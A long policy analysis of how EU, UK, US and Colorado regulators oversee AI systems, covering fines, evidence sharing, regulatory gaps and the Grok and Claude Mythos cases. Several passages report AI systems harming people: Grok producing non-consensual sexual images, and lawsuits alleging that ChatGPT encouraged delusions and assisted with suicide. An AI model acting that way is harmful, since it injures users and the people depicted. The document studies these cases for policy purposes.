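With so many supervisors, a company could receive several fines for one mistake. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's rules on models, 4% under the GDPR and 6% under the DSA, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, those maximums add up to €1.3 billion.

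The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a second trial or punishment for the same offence after a final decision, a principle known as *ne bis in idem*. It also covers administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal, as fines of this size very probably are. The CJEU explained the principle's limits in two judgments on 22 March 2022.

The first (C-117/20) concerned bpost, Belgium's postal company. In 2011 the postal regulator fined it €2.3 million for a system of discounts that it considered discriminatory. A court later annulled that fine because it found no discrimination. Meanwhile, the competition authority had fined bpost about €37.4 million because it considered the same discounts an abuse of a dominant position. The company argued that a final acquittal under postal law ruled out the second fine. The Court held that authorities can bring two cases over the same facts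 if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims and these conditions are met:

- Clear rules allow the company to predict that both laws might apply and that the authorities will coordinate.
- The authorities do coordinate, and act close together in time.
- The penalties taken together match the seriousness of the offences.

In *Nordzucker* (C-151/20), the German and Austrian authorities both enforced competition law. Germany had fined the sugar producer Südzucker for a cartel, and Austria's authority then sought another fine, relying on a telephone call about the Austrian market that the German decision had mentioned. The Court held that Austria could impose a second penalty only if Germany had not already punished the cartel's effects in Austria, because otherwise both authorities would be punishing the same facts for the same purpose.

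The *bpost* test fits a chatbot on a very large platform because the AI Act regulates how a company designs the chatbot, while the DSA regulates the risks its service creates for society. The Commission could therefore fine the company under both laws, provided it coordinates the cases and keeps the total fine reasonable, as called for in recital 32. A failure to coordinate would be hard to excuse, since the AI Office and the DSA team both belong to the Commission.

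It is more doubtful whether two countries can both fine a firm under the AI Act. Suppose Italian and Dutch authorities both find that a software firm never tested its hiring tool for bias. Both are enforcing the same law for the same purpose, so *Nordzucker* would allow the second fine only if the first decision did not cover the Dutch market. A cartel can have separate effects in each country, but the missing bias test is a single failure during development, regardless of where the firm later sold the tool. Article 99(7) directs authorities to take account of fines that other market surveillance authorities have already imposed for the same infringement. This suggests lawmakers expected several fines, though the Court might not allow them.

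The same problem can arise with criminal law. Someone who uses AI to make sexual images of a child breaks one of the AI Act's bans and also commits a crime. Recital 15 requires member states to respect the bar on double punishment if the Act's penalty is criminal in nature.

The bar on double punishment doesn't apply when two different companies are fined, for example if the AI Office fines a chatbot's developer and a national authority fines the insurer that misused it.

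The case law gives authorities a strong reason to consult each other early. If a data protection authority quickly imposes a small fine without consulting anyone and the decision becomes final, a market surveillance authority may be unable to punish the company later over the same facts. A company facing several investigations might try to settle first with the most lenient authority.

### Limits on sharing evidence

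The amendment restricts authorities' use of each other's evidence, which makes coordination harder. Under Article 75a(8), information that the AI Office collects with its investigative powers over AI systems can be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". According to Recital 32, authorities may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the DSA, or vice versa, only if the company agrees.

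These limits protect the right to a fair defence. When the AI Office requests information, it must state the legal basis and the purpose, so that the company knows what it may be accused of and can decide how to answer. A company that explains its chatbot's logs in an AI Act case shouldn't later find that its answers are also being used in a DSA case, where the fines are higher. The limits may also make companies more open with the AI Office, which relies heavily on discussions with them.

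The need for consent also complicates work inside the Commission. For example, its DSA investigation into X over the Grok chatbot may produce documents relevant to the AI Act's new ban on non-consensual sexual images, but the AI Office would need X's consent to use them. Companies will presumably agree when sharing saves them work and refuse when the documents are damaging. Under the *bpost* judgment, authorities are supposed to coordinate two sets of proceedings, but recital 32 lets the company under investigation decide whether they can share its evidence.

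Article 75a(8) doesn't stop the AI Office from using evidence about a chatbot in a case about the underlying model, because the AI Act covers both. Nor does it cover serious incident reports, because it applies only to information collected under Article 75a, and providers submit those reports under Article 75(1a). Recital 32 would still restrict the use of those reports in a DSA case, but a recital isn't binding by itself.

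In a 1992 case about Spanish banks (C-67/91), the Court held that national authorities couldn't use information from the Commission's competition inquiries as evidence, but could treat it as a reason to open their own investigation. If the Court applied the same approach here, the DSA team could learn of a problem from the AI Office and then request the documents again under its own powers. The second request would take time and alert the company, though the AI Office can order the company to keep the relevant data for the AI Act case.

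It is less clear what evidence fundamental-rights bodies can obtain and use. Article 77 requires market surveillance authorities to give them documents and exchange information with them, including for the enforcement of other EU laws. The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for systems under Article 75(1). Suppose a Dutch equality body asks it for test results on an AI company's own hiring chatbot, to use in a discrimination case. Article 77 suggests that the Office should provide them, but Article 75a(8) forbids using them for anything except the AI Act. Because Article 77 is part of the AI Act, helping rights bodies could count as one of the Act's purposes. The Commission should confirm that reading before the high-risk duties begin, because otherwise equality bodies could get better evidence about a small firm's hiring tool than about one from a leading AI company.

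The Commission has a simpler remedy for cases under both the AI Act and the DSA. It can send the company the same questions under both laws at the start, stating the legal basis and purpose under each law. The company would then know what it was defending itself against, and the teams enforcing the two laws could both lawfully use the answers.

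## Which advanced AI systems fall between regulators?

Some advanced AI systems fall outside the rules that the missing authorities would enforce, so appointing those authorities would not close every gap. A definition, a starting date or the limits of a sector regulator's powers can exclude a system.

### A chatbot that judges a mole

An app sold for checking whether moles look cancerous is a medical device. A notified body has to assess it, and the AI Act's high-risk duties are due to apply to it from August 2028. If someone shows a photograph of a mole to a general chatbot instead, the same underlying model may give the same answer, but probably neither the medical device rules nor the high-risk duties apply.

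Under both laws, the maker's stated purpose for a product matters much more than what the product can do. In a 2012 case about a system that records electrical signals from the brain (C-219/11), the EU's top court held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use.

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That month it launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, but left the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the launch. OpenAI described the product as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That description may be sincere, but statements like it also decide whether medical device law applies.

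The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, does not include investment advice. A chatbot that tells someone to put their pension into one company's shares is therefore not high-risk under the Act, even if its maker advertises it for that purpose. EU investment law does require a licence for personal recommendations, and whether it applies depends less on how the maker labels the product. But supervisors mostly inspect firms that have applied for a licence, and a chatbot's maker can argue that the chatbot offers general information.

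The European Commission has tried to limit how far providers can avoid high-risk classification through the way they describe their systems. Its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May and were open for comment until 23 June. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the draft addresses systems that a provider presents as usable in many contexts without defining the permitted uses or excluding high-risk ones. A general-purpose system counts as high-risk under the draft unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, according to another law firm's summary, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

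This approach covers a provider that says nothing, but a provider can still avoid it by writing a clear exclusion. The word "consistently" helps a little, because a company could not rule out recruitment in its terms of service and then advertise how well its chatbot ranks CVs. One of the draft's examples goes further by making the outcome depend on how the system behaves, which is a better test than a sentence in the terms of service. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that, in this example, a chatbot can stay outside the high-risk category for elections if it clearly tells users that it cannot give voting advice.

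The guidelines cannot extend this test to the mole, because Annex III covers no medical advice except emergency triage. Device law would have to adopt a similar approach. No one else takes on the missing duties either. A hospital that used the chatbot to sort emergency patients would become its provider under Article 25, but a person asking about their own mole has no duties under the Act. A stricter rule would also have a drawback, because a chatbot that refused every medical question could not help people who cannot easily see a doctor.

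### Agents that work across several sectors

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps using other software, such as email or a bank's website. Suppose a self-employed builder tells an agent to "deal with my back injury". It reads his scan report, decides that surgery is urgent, books a private clinic, sells some of his shares to pay the deposit and files an insurance claim.

If the agent misread the scan, the builder would have sold his savings for an operation he didn't need, even if every later step was lawful and technically correct. The securities supervisor would see an ordinary sale, and the insurance supervisor would see an ordinary claim. Only the device authority has the expertise to find the mistake, but it may have no power over an agent that nobody sold as a medical product.

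A horizontal law should handle this kind of problem well. The AI Act classifies a whole system by its intended purposes, so an agent offered for hiring staff is high-risk even if it also books travel. One authority could then examine the full chain of decisions. But a provider can describe its agent as a general assistant and exclude high-risk uses, as it can with a chatbot. If that works, the agent is not high-risk and the duty to keep automatic logs does not apply. The bank and the insurer would each have a record of one step, and nobody would have to keep a record linking the two steps.

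p4sc4l's newsletter article *EU’s draft high-risk AI guidelines* counts the treatment of complex and agentic systems among the draft's significant moves. It also notes that human involvement does not by itself change a system's classification, so a provider could not avoid the high-risk label merely by making the user click "approve" before each step.

### Safety components and designs already on sale

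The EU's 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, better performance or non-safety quality control. Its recitals also make it the provider's job to determine whether preventing harm is one of the system's purposes.

Under Article 6(1b), an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever the provider calls it. This limits the gap that careful wording could open. For example, a gas boiler might use AI to adjust the mixture of air and gas to save fuel. If a bad adjustment could fill a room with carbon monoxide, the AI is a safety component. But if a conventional sensor would shut the boiler down first, the manufacturer can argue that the AI's failure endangers nobody.

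This may be true, and a notified body would still examine the boiler under the law on gas appliances. But while a provider that decides an Annex III system is harmless must register that conclusion, the boiler's manufacturer does not have to register its own, so an authority may never learn of it.

The exemption for designs already on the market is the larger gap. Under Article 111(2), a software firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it to private employers in 2035 without meeting Articles 9 to 15, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline to comply. The exemption applies to "operators", which includes deployers, so the employers apparently don't have to oversee the tool or keep its logs either, though the Act's bans still apply.

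Recital 39's rule on units of the same type and model works well for lifts, but an online hiring tool has no units, and its supplier may switch to a newer general-purpose AI model every few months. Such a switch ought to count as a significant change, because the model makes the judgments. The supplier could argue that the design has not changed because the inputs and scoring criteria are the same, and the article does not settle the point.

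There is a reasonable case for some exemption, because without one companies would have to reassess thousands of existing products at once, when standards are late and assessors are scarce. But an exemption with no end date favours older products over a competitor that launches in January 2028 and has to test for bias. Lawmakers could have given private users a deadline too, even a generous one.

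### Products whose AI rules do not exist yet

AI rules may take effect much later for Section B products than for other high-risk systems. Machinery has a deadline, but cars, trains, aircraft and tractors do not. Recital 27 states only that their sectoral laws will include the requirements "in due course".

Suppose a driverless tractor's camera fails to recognise a child standing in tall maize. Tractor law and general liability rules apply, so the manufacturer cannot ignore the danger. But no AI-specific rule yet requires the manufacturer to check whether the camera's training images included children, or to keep logs that would show investigators what the camera detected.

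The amendment lets companies begin testing before those rules exist. Under the new Article 60a, a member state can allow tests of Section B products in real conditions to see whether they meet Articles 8 to 15. The state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the company must agree a testing plan with an authority. A manufacturer could therefore test its tractor against requirements that the tractor does not yet have to meet to be sold.

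### What the duties on frontier models cover

The AI Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk normally begin at the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates a model's total as six times the number of parameters, which are the model's adjustable values, times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need

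6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

slightly above the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to show that the model is not dangerous after all. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

A systemic risk comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU and can spread widely. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists four that developers should always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to set limits in advance on the risk they will accept, test their models against those limits and give the AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to report serious incidents by set deadlines,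 which can be as short as two days if a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These duties are aimed at catastrophes. A developer could fulfil all of them without checking whether its model reads chest X-rays less accurately in women, because the Act leaves that check to whoever builds the medical product. This division of labour is sensible if that company and the regulator that checks the product can find out enough about the underlying model.

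### What a hospital or bank regulator can see

Suppose a company builds its X-ray tool on another firm's general-purpose model. The model's developer must give the company documents describing the model's capabilities, limits and architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. The notified body sees these documents if they are in the device's technical file. But they may not show, for example, whether the training data included the test images, which would make the tool's accuracy look better than it is.

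The model's developer keeps fuller documentation for the AI Office and for national authorities that enforce the AI Act. A device authority can request this documentation, usually through the AI Office, if its government has made it one of those enforcers. The European Central Bank does not enforce the Act, so it has no right to request the documentation when it examines a bank whose fraud controls rely on the same model. It can question the bank, but the bank may know little more than what the developer chose to disclose.

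The amended Article 25 strengthens the position of companies that build on someone else's AI. It does so in two ways:

- If a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate. It has to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing.
- If a company supplies a component for a high-risk system, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The amendment explicitly adds AI models to the list of components. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not.

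Authorities can now fine companies that break either rule. However, the original provider is exempt from the first duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One such sentence in a chatbot's terms of service can therefore both keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category and free its maker from having to help anyone who ignores the restriction.

The second rule has no such exception, but it relies on a contract. A small device company has little bargaining power against a leading AI developer, and if the developer offers only a standard document, the company may have to accept it or find another model. Both rules give rights to companies, not regulators, and take effect only when the other high-risk duties do.

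### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

A model can also endanger companies that do not use it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic did not release it publicly. Kutler and Weldon (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos* that the company offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, whose first partners included Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the American bank JPMorgan Chase.

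That first group contained only one bank, according to StratNews Global's *EU should seek access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Retail Banker International reports that several other American banks then gained access, and that people familiar with the plans expected European banks to follow within days or weeks. On 19 May, Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that European banks were still waiting. Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* reports that Japan had gained access and that large American banks were rushing to fix thousands of vulnerabilities.

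The delay mattered because a bank with access could look for its own flaws before an attacker did. Other banks had to wait for software companies to publish fixes, which give attackers clues about the flaws they repair. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the European Central Bank's (ECB) supervisory board, warned that attackers can now reverse-engineer a fix within 30 minutes, according to *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*. A bank that installs updates once a month would be exposed for weeks.

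European authorities mostly used their powers over banks. In April, ECB supervisors began gathering information about Anthropic's new model to question banks about their preparations (Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026)). They did this through their regular contacts with banks, whereas American authorities took a more ad hoc approach, according to Reuters. In May, the ECB summoned all 111 large banks it supervises.

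The main law behind these efforts is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to manage technology risks. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* explains that the ECB can demand repair plans with deadlines and tests that imitate real attacks, but that DORA does not require supervisors to guarantee banks the tools for such tests. DORA also gives European authorities some power over technology companies that banks rely on heavily. This power helps when a bank buys a service from an AI developer, but the danger here came from a model that most European banks could not buy.

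The authorities could only ask Anthropic to cooperate. Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow* reports that the Commission received a technical briefing and was assessing Mythos in light of EU law. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models, and it was debatable whether those rules covered a model that Anthropic was not yet offering in the EU. Michael Theurer, chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, urged the Commission and European governments to officially request access. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, arranged for its chair, Andrew Bailey, to meet the company.

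The ECB's demand for faster repairs was probably the most useful response, and it needed no new law. A right to demand access to such a model would be harder to justify, because each additional user makes a leak or misuse more likely. Still, Anthropic decided which countries' banks could prepare first, and no European authority had a clear power to review that decision.

### The Grok images

The Grok case involved far more regulators. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The organisation AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those images showed people presenting as women, according to Computer Weekly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research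 that found at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

Grok's developer, xAI, also owned X, but Grok was available separately as well. This affected which laws applied.

| Authority | Law | Main question | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator (12 January 2026) | Online Safety Act | Did X protect users from illegal content? | Does not cover most images that a chatbot makes for one person |
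| European Commission (26 January) | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Did X assess and reduce Grok's risks? | The strictest duties cover only very large services |
| The UK's data protection authority, the ICO (3 February) | Data protection law | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and build in safeguards? | Requires personal data |
| Paris prosecutors (searched X's offices on 3 February) | French criminal law | Did anyone commit an offence? | They must prove specific crimes |
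| Ireland's data protection authority (17 February) | GDPR | Did X use Europeans' data lawfully? | Requires personal data |

Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia acted more quickly, temporarily banning Grok (The Express Tribune, 2026). According to ShareCompare (2026), X restricted image editing and blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing in places where this was illegal, but did not name those places. Politico found that the changes did not apply to users of Grok's built-in assistant (BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*).

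The clearest gap was in the United Kingdom. Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. If someone made an illegal image in the separate Grok app and did not share it there with other users, Ofcom was "unable to investigate" its creation. It could consider only whether the app needed age checks for pornography. Data protection law partly filled the gap, because the images used personal data and the ICO could therefore examine the app's safeguards. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one, became a crime only on 6 February.

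In the EU, the DSA required X to give the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok functions that would critically change the platform's risks. Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026) reports that the Commission suspected X had not done so and ordered it to keep its internal records about Grok until at least the end of 2026. But the DSA regulates online services and does not stop a company from selling an image generator that lacks safeguards. The AI Act regulates what companies can sell, but its list of bans did not include such tools. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who works on the Act, said this was "clearly a harm that was envisaged to be banned".

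### A ban that looks beyond intended purpose

The deal of 7 May added the missing ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The part on non-consensual material covers images, video and audio, but only realistic depictions of identifiable people. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

A provider breaks the law if it sells a system for this purpose, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them. The recitals list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Someone who uses the system professionally breaks the law only if they set out to make the images.

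The second test for providers differs significantly from the high-risk rules. Because the ban also depends on what people can foreseeably make a system do, a company cannot avoid it by writing "do not undress people" in its terms of service. The ban therefore covers a general chatbot like Grok as well as apps sold for "nudification".

Enforcement has begun slowly. On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online, according to research reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, a site governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent the spread of such tools. It is also consulting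 on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Are these really failures of enforcement?

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition. In Vergnolle's view, the Commission already had the law it needed and should have used it sooner. The DSA required X to look for serious risks on its platform every year, but X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports. Vergnolle argues that X should have done so because every version of Grok was either part of X's service or closely related to it. In one of the reports, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

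The slow investigations support this argument, because a new ban does little for victims if authorities take as long to apply it. On 3 December, more than ten months after the Commission opened its case, Vergnolle was still urging it to reach a meaningful outcome. Ofcom's case was also open in mid-October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by then the regulator had found a flaw in X's age checks for pornography, which X then fixed, and had narrowed the case to illegal content, but had not concluded whether X broke the law.

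But existing law had gaps. The ten nudification sites together had only about six million EU visits in October, far below the user threshold for the DSA's strictest duties. Prosecutors and data protection authorities could pursue them, but usually only after someone had made images of a real person. The ban lets an authority act against the tool itself. In the case of the separate Grok app, Ofcom could not investigate how people created those images because Parliament had not given it the power to do so.

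Existing law offers a remedy to a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassured about a mole, but it doesn't require anyone to test the chatbot's medical answers before millions of people rely on them. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so the patient might win compensation if they can show that the chatbot was defective and caused them harm. Consumer law also forbids misleading claims.

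Lawmakers could copy the foreseeability test from the nudification ban into device law. But medical questions are foreseeable for any general chatbot, so the test would make every one of them a medical device, even though many people have good reasons to ask about their health. The nudification ban doesn't have this problem because almost no one has a legitimate reason to undress strangers in photographs. A narrower rule might apply only when a chatbot gives a diagnosis or tells someone they do not need a doctor.

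## What happens in countries that combine the rules differently?

The United Kingdom has no general AI law and asks its existing regulators to apply shared principles. The United States combines federal sector agencies and general consumer law with state AI laws. South Korea has a general AI law, as the EU does, but companies can meet some of its requirements through what they already do under sectoral law. A tool that ranks job applicants is a useful test of all three designs, because hiring rarely has a specialist regulator and the main risk, discrimination, falls under several laws.

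### The United Kingdom's shared principles

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that asked regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. The principles have no legal force. Each regulator decides what they mean in its own field and can enforce them only through powers it already has.

The UK has no AI law, so sectoral law has little to duplicate. The maker of an X-ray triage tool follows the device rules and doesn't prepare a second set of evidence for an AI regulator. But existing regulators still overlap with each other. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checks whether a lender treats its customers well, while the data protection authority, the ICO, enforces the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Both can examine the same credit score for "fairness", a term the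 white paper gave them without a common test. The FCA takes it to mean mainly good outcomes for customers, and the ICO takes it to mean using customers' data in ways they could reasonably expect.

Missing oversight is the larger problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, found in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, education and policing, had no regulator, or only partial regulation, to put the principles into practice. Rejected job applicants can sue employers under equality law, but no authority routinely inspects how companies hire.

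The ICO has covered part of this gap. In November 2024 it published audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. These are improvements, but the audits were voluntary and mainly checked data handling, which can be lawful even when a tool is bad at recognising qualified people.

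Parliament has since loosened one of the protections the ICO enforces. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make fully automated decisions in more situations than the EU's GDPR does, as long as people can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data.

A specialist regulator may still fail to act. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK's financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the Financial Conduct Authority to explain how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI. So even in finance, where the UK's approach should work best, companies and customers could not easily tell what existing rules required of AI systems.

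The UK government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in July 2024, but no general AI law has followed. It has moved further on chatbots, saying in February 2026 that it would make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. That would close much of the gap that the Grok case exposed, but it wouldn't help someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a mole, because bad medical advice is not normally illegal content.

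### A forum without powers

British regulators coordinate partly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The ICO, Ofcom and the competition authority founded it in 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. The forum cannot give its members orders. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended establishing it in law and requiring regulators to consult each other, but it remains voluntary.

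The forum has published joint research and helped its members plan their work together. Its most practical project was the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that opened in April 2024. A company with a question that concerned at least two of the four regulators could submit it once and receive a joint answer. The forum published anonymised answers so that other companies could use them.

This is a sensible remedy for small companies that don't know whom to ask. But the advice was informal, so a regulator could still take a different view later. The forum is also limited in what it can answer, because neither the equality regulator nor the medical device regulator is a member. The maker of a hiring tool could get joint advice about data protection and competition, but its most important question would probably be about discrimination.

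### American agencies and general consumer law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, banking agencies examine banks' models, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces workplace discrimination law. These agencies can apply their existing powers to AI without waiting for an AI law. Sectoral law can also adapt to software faster than a general law might. For example, a device manufacturer can agree on planned updates with the FDA in advance, then retrain its X-ray tool within the agreed limits without a new application.

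The weakness is that protection depends on each agency's priorities. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a group. Bias in hiring software often takes this form because it can arise without anyone intending it. The law still applies, and applicants can sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a rejected applicant proceed with claims against a screening-software company, on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers using its software. But an applicant first has to suspect that software was the problem, and then find the money and evidence for a lawsuit.

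General consumer law reaches systems that belong to no sector. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), an October Axios report, describes how the Commission is using that power to investigate AI developers. The FTC had already subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

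State attorneys general have similar powers. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

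These cases avoid the problem of intended purpose that limits the EU's rules. An attorney general doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a medical device, only that OpenAI misled or mistreated consumers. But the suits come after people have allegedly suffered harm, and a deception claim depends heavily on what a company said, so it is harder to bring one against a developer that promises very little. Courts and settlements may also set standards for chatbots that no legislature has debated, and several states could win different orders about the same product.

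### Colorado's AI law, before and after

Colorado tried to prevent algorithmic discrimination through its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It was the first comprehensive state law on AI, and it covered high-risk systems used for important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Both developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination. They were presumed to have done so if they followed specified steps, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises. For deployers, these included a risk management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly review.

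None of these duties ever took effect. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they agreed only to delay the Act until June 2026. A working group then looked for a compromise.

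Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. The Justice Department moved to join the case and argued that the Act violated the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". In effect, the department alleged that the state law contradicted the Constitution by forcing companies to discriminate. No court ruled on this claim. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a court order paused the law on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189.

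The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty to prevent it; existing discrimination law applies |
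| Assessments | Impact assessment and yearly review expected of deployers | None |
| After an unfavourable decision | A chance to correct data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible | An explanation within 30 days, a way to correct data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Insurers | Deemed compliant if they follow the state's insurance law on algorithms | The same for insurance business, but not for hiring |
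| Banks | Deemed compliant if regulators examine them under suitable AI rules | Covered, but a federal credit notice can also serve as the state notice |
| Hospitals and medical devices | Narrower exemptions | Mostly exempt |

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy and civil liberties group EPIC, describes the change as a repeal of significant portions of the original law, which seems fair. An employer that buys a biased hiring tool must now tell rejected applicants that it used the tool, but the AI law no longer requires anyone to check for bias beforehand. Other parts of the replacement help applicants. If an applicant wins a discrimination case, the court divides the fault between the developer and the employer, and neither can use a contract to shift responsibility for its own discrimination to the other.

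### What the exemptions replace

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes accommodations for particular sectors as absent or underdeveloped in Colorado's 2024 Act. For banks, however, the new law is in some ways less accommodating. It drops the conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies and so brings many more of them into scope, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*.

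Federal law already requires a lender to explain a refusal. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), if that letter also meets Colorado's requirements, the lender doesn't have to send another one, and it may add a short statement that it used an automated system. The exception covers only notices, so the applicant can still ask the lender for corrections and human review.

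The exemption for insurers is broader but also well founded. Insurers that follow Colorado's insurance law on algorithms and predictive models count as complying with the general AI law in their insurance business. The insurance law prohibits unfair discrimination, so an insurer's customers may now have better protection against a biased model than job applicants do. The general AI law applies if the insurer uses AI to hire staff.

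The main exemption for health care is less convincing. It covers hospitals, health insurers and other organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy and security of health information. But keeping a patient's records confidential doesn't show that an algorithm allocates care fairly. Other federal laws prohibit discrimination in health care, but the exemption applies whether or not they require comparable explanations or human review. The separate exemption for devices under FDA oversight makes more sense, because the FDA looks at the product itself.

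Hospitals must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and must provide more information if AI helps decide who gets financial assistance. But hospitals are also exempt from the section that puts the attorney general in charge of enforcement, so the state would apparently have to rely on its general consumer protection law if a hospital ignored these duties.

General chatbots are outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and their terms of use prohibit such uses. This resembles how providers can exclude high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act, but the exclusion ends if an employer sets up the chatbot to rank applicants. The employer then has a deployer's duties, but a developer that never offered the chatbot for hiring normally doesn't have to supply documentation for that use.

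### Enforcing the law with two-fifths of a post

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and people cannot sue under the AI law itself. If a violation seems fixable, the company first gets 60 days to fix it, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time position. One person working two days a week cannot check many of the employers, banks, landlords and schools that the law covers, so most enforcement will probably depend on complaints.

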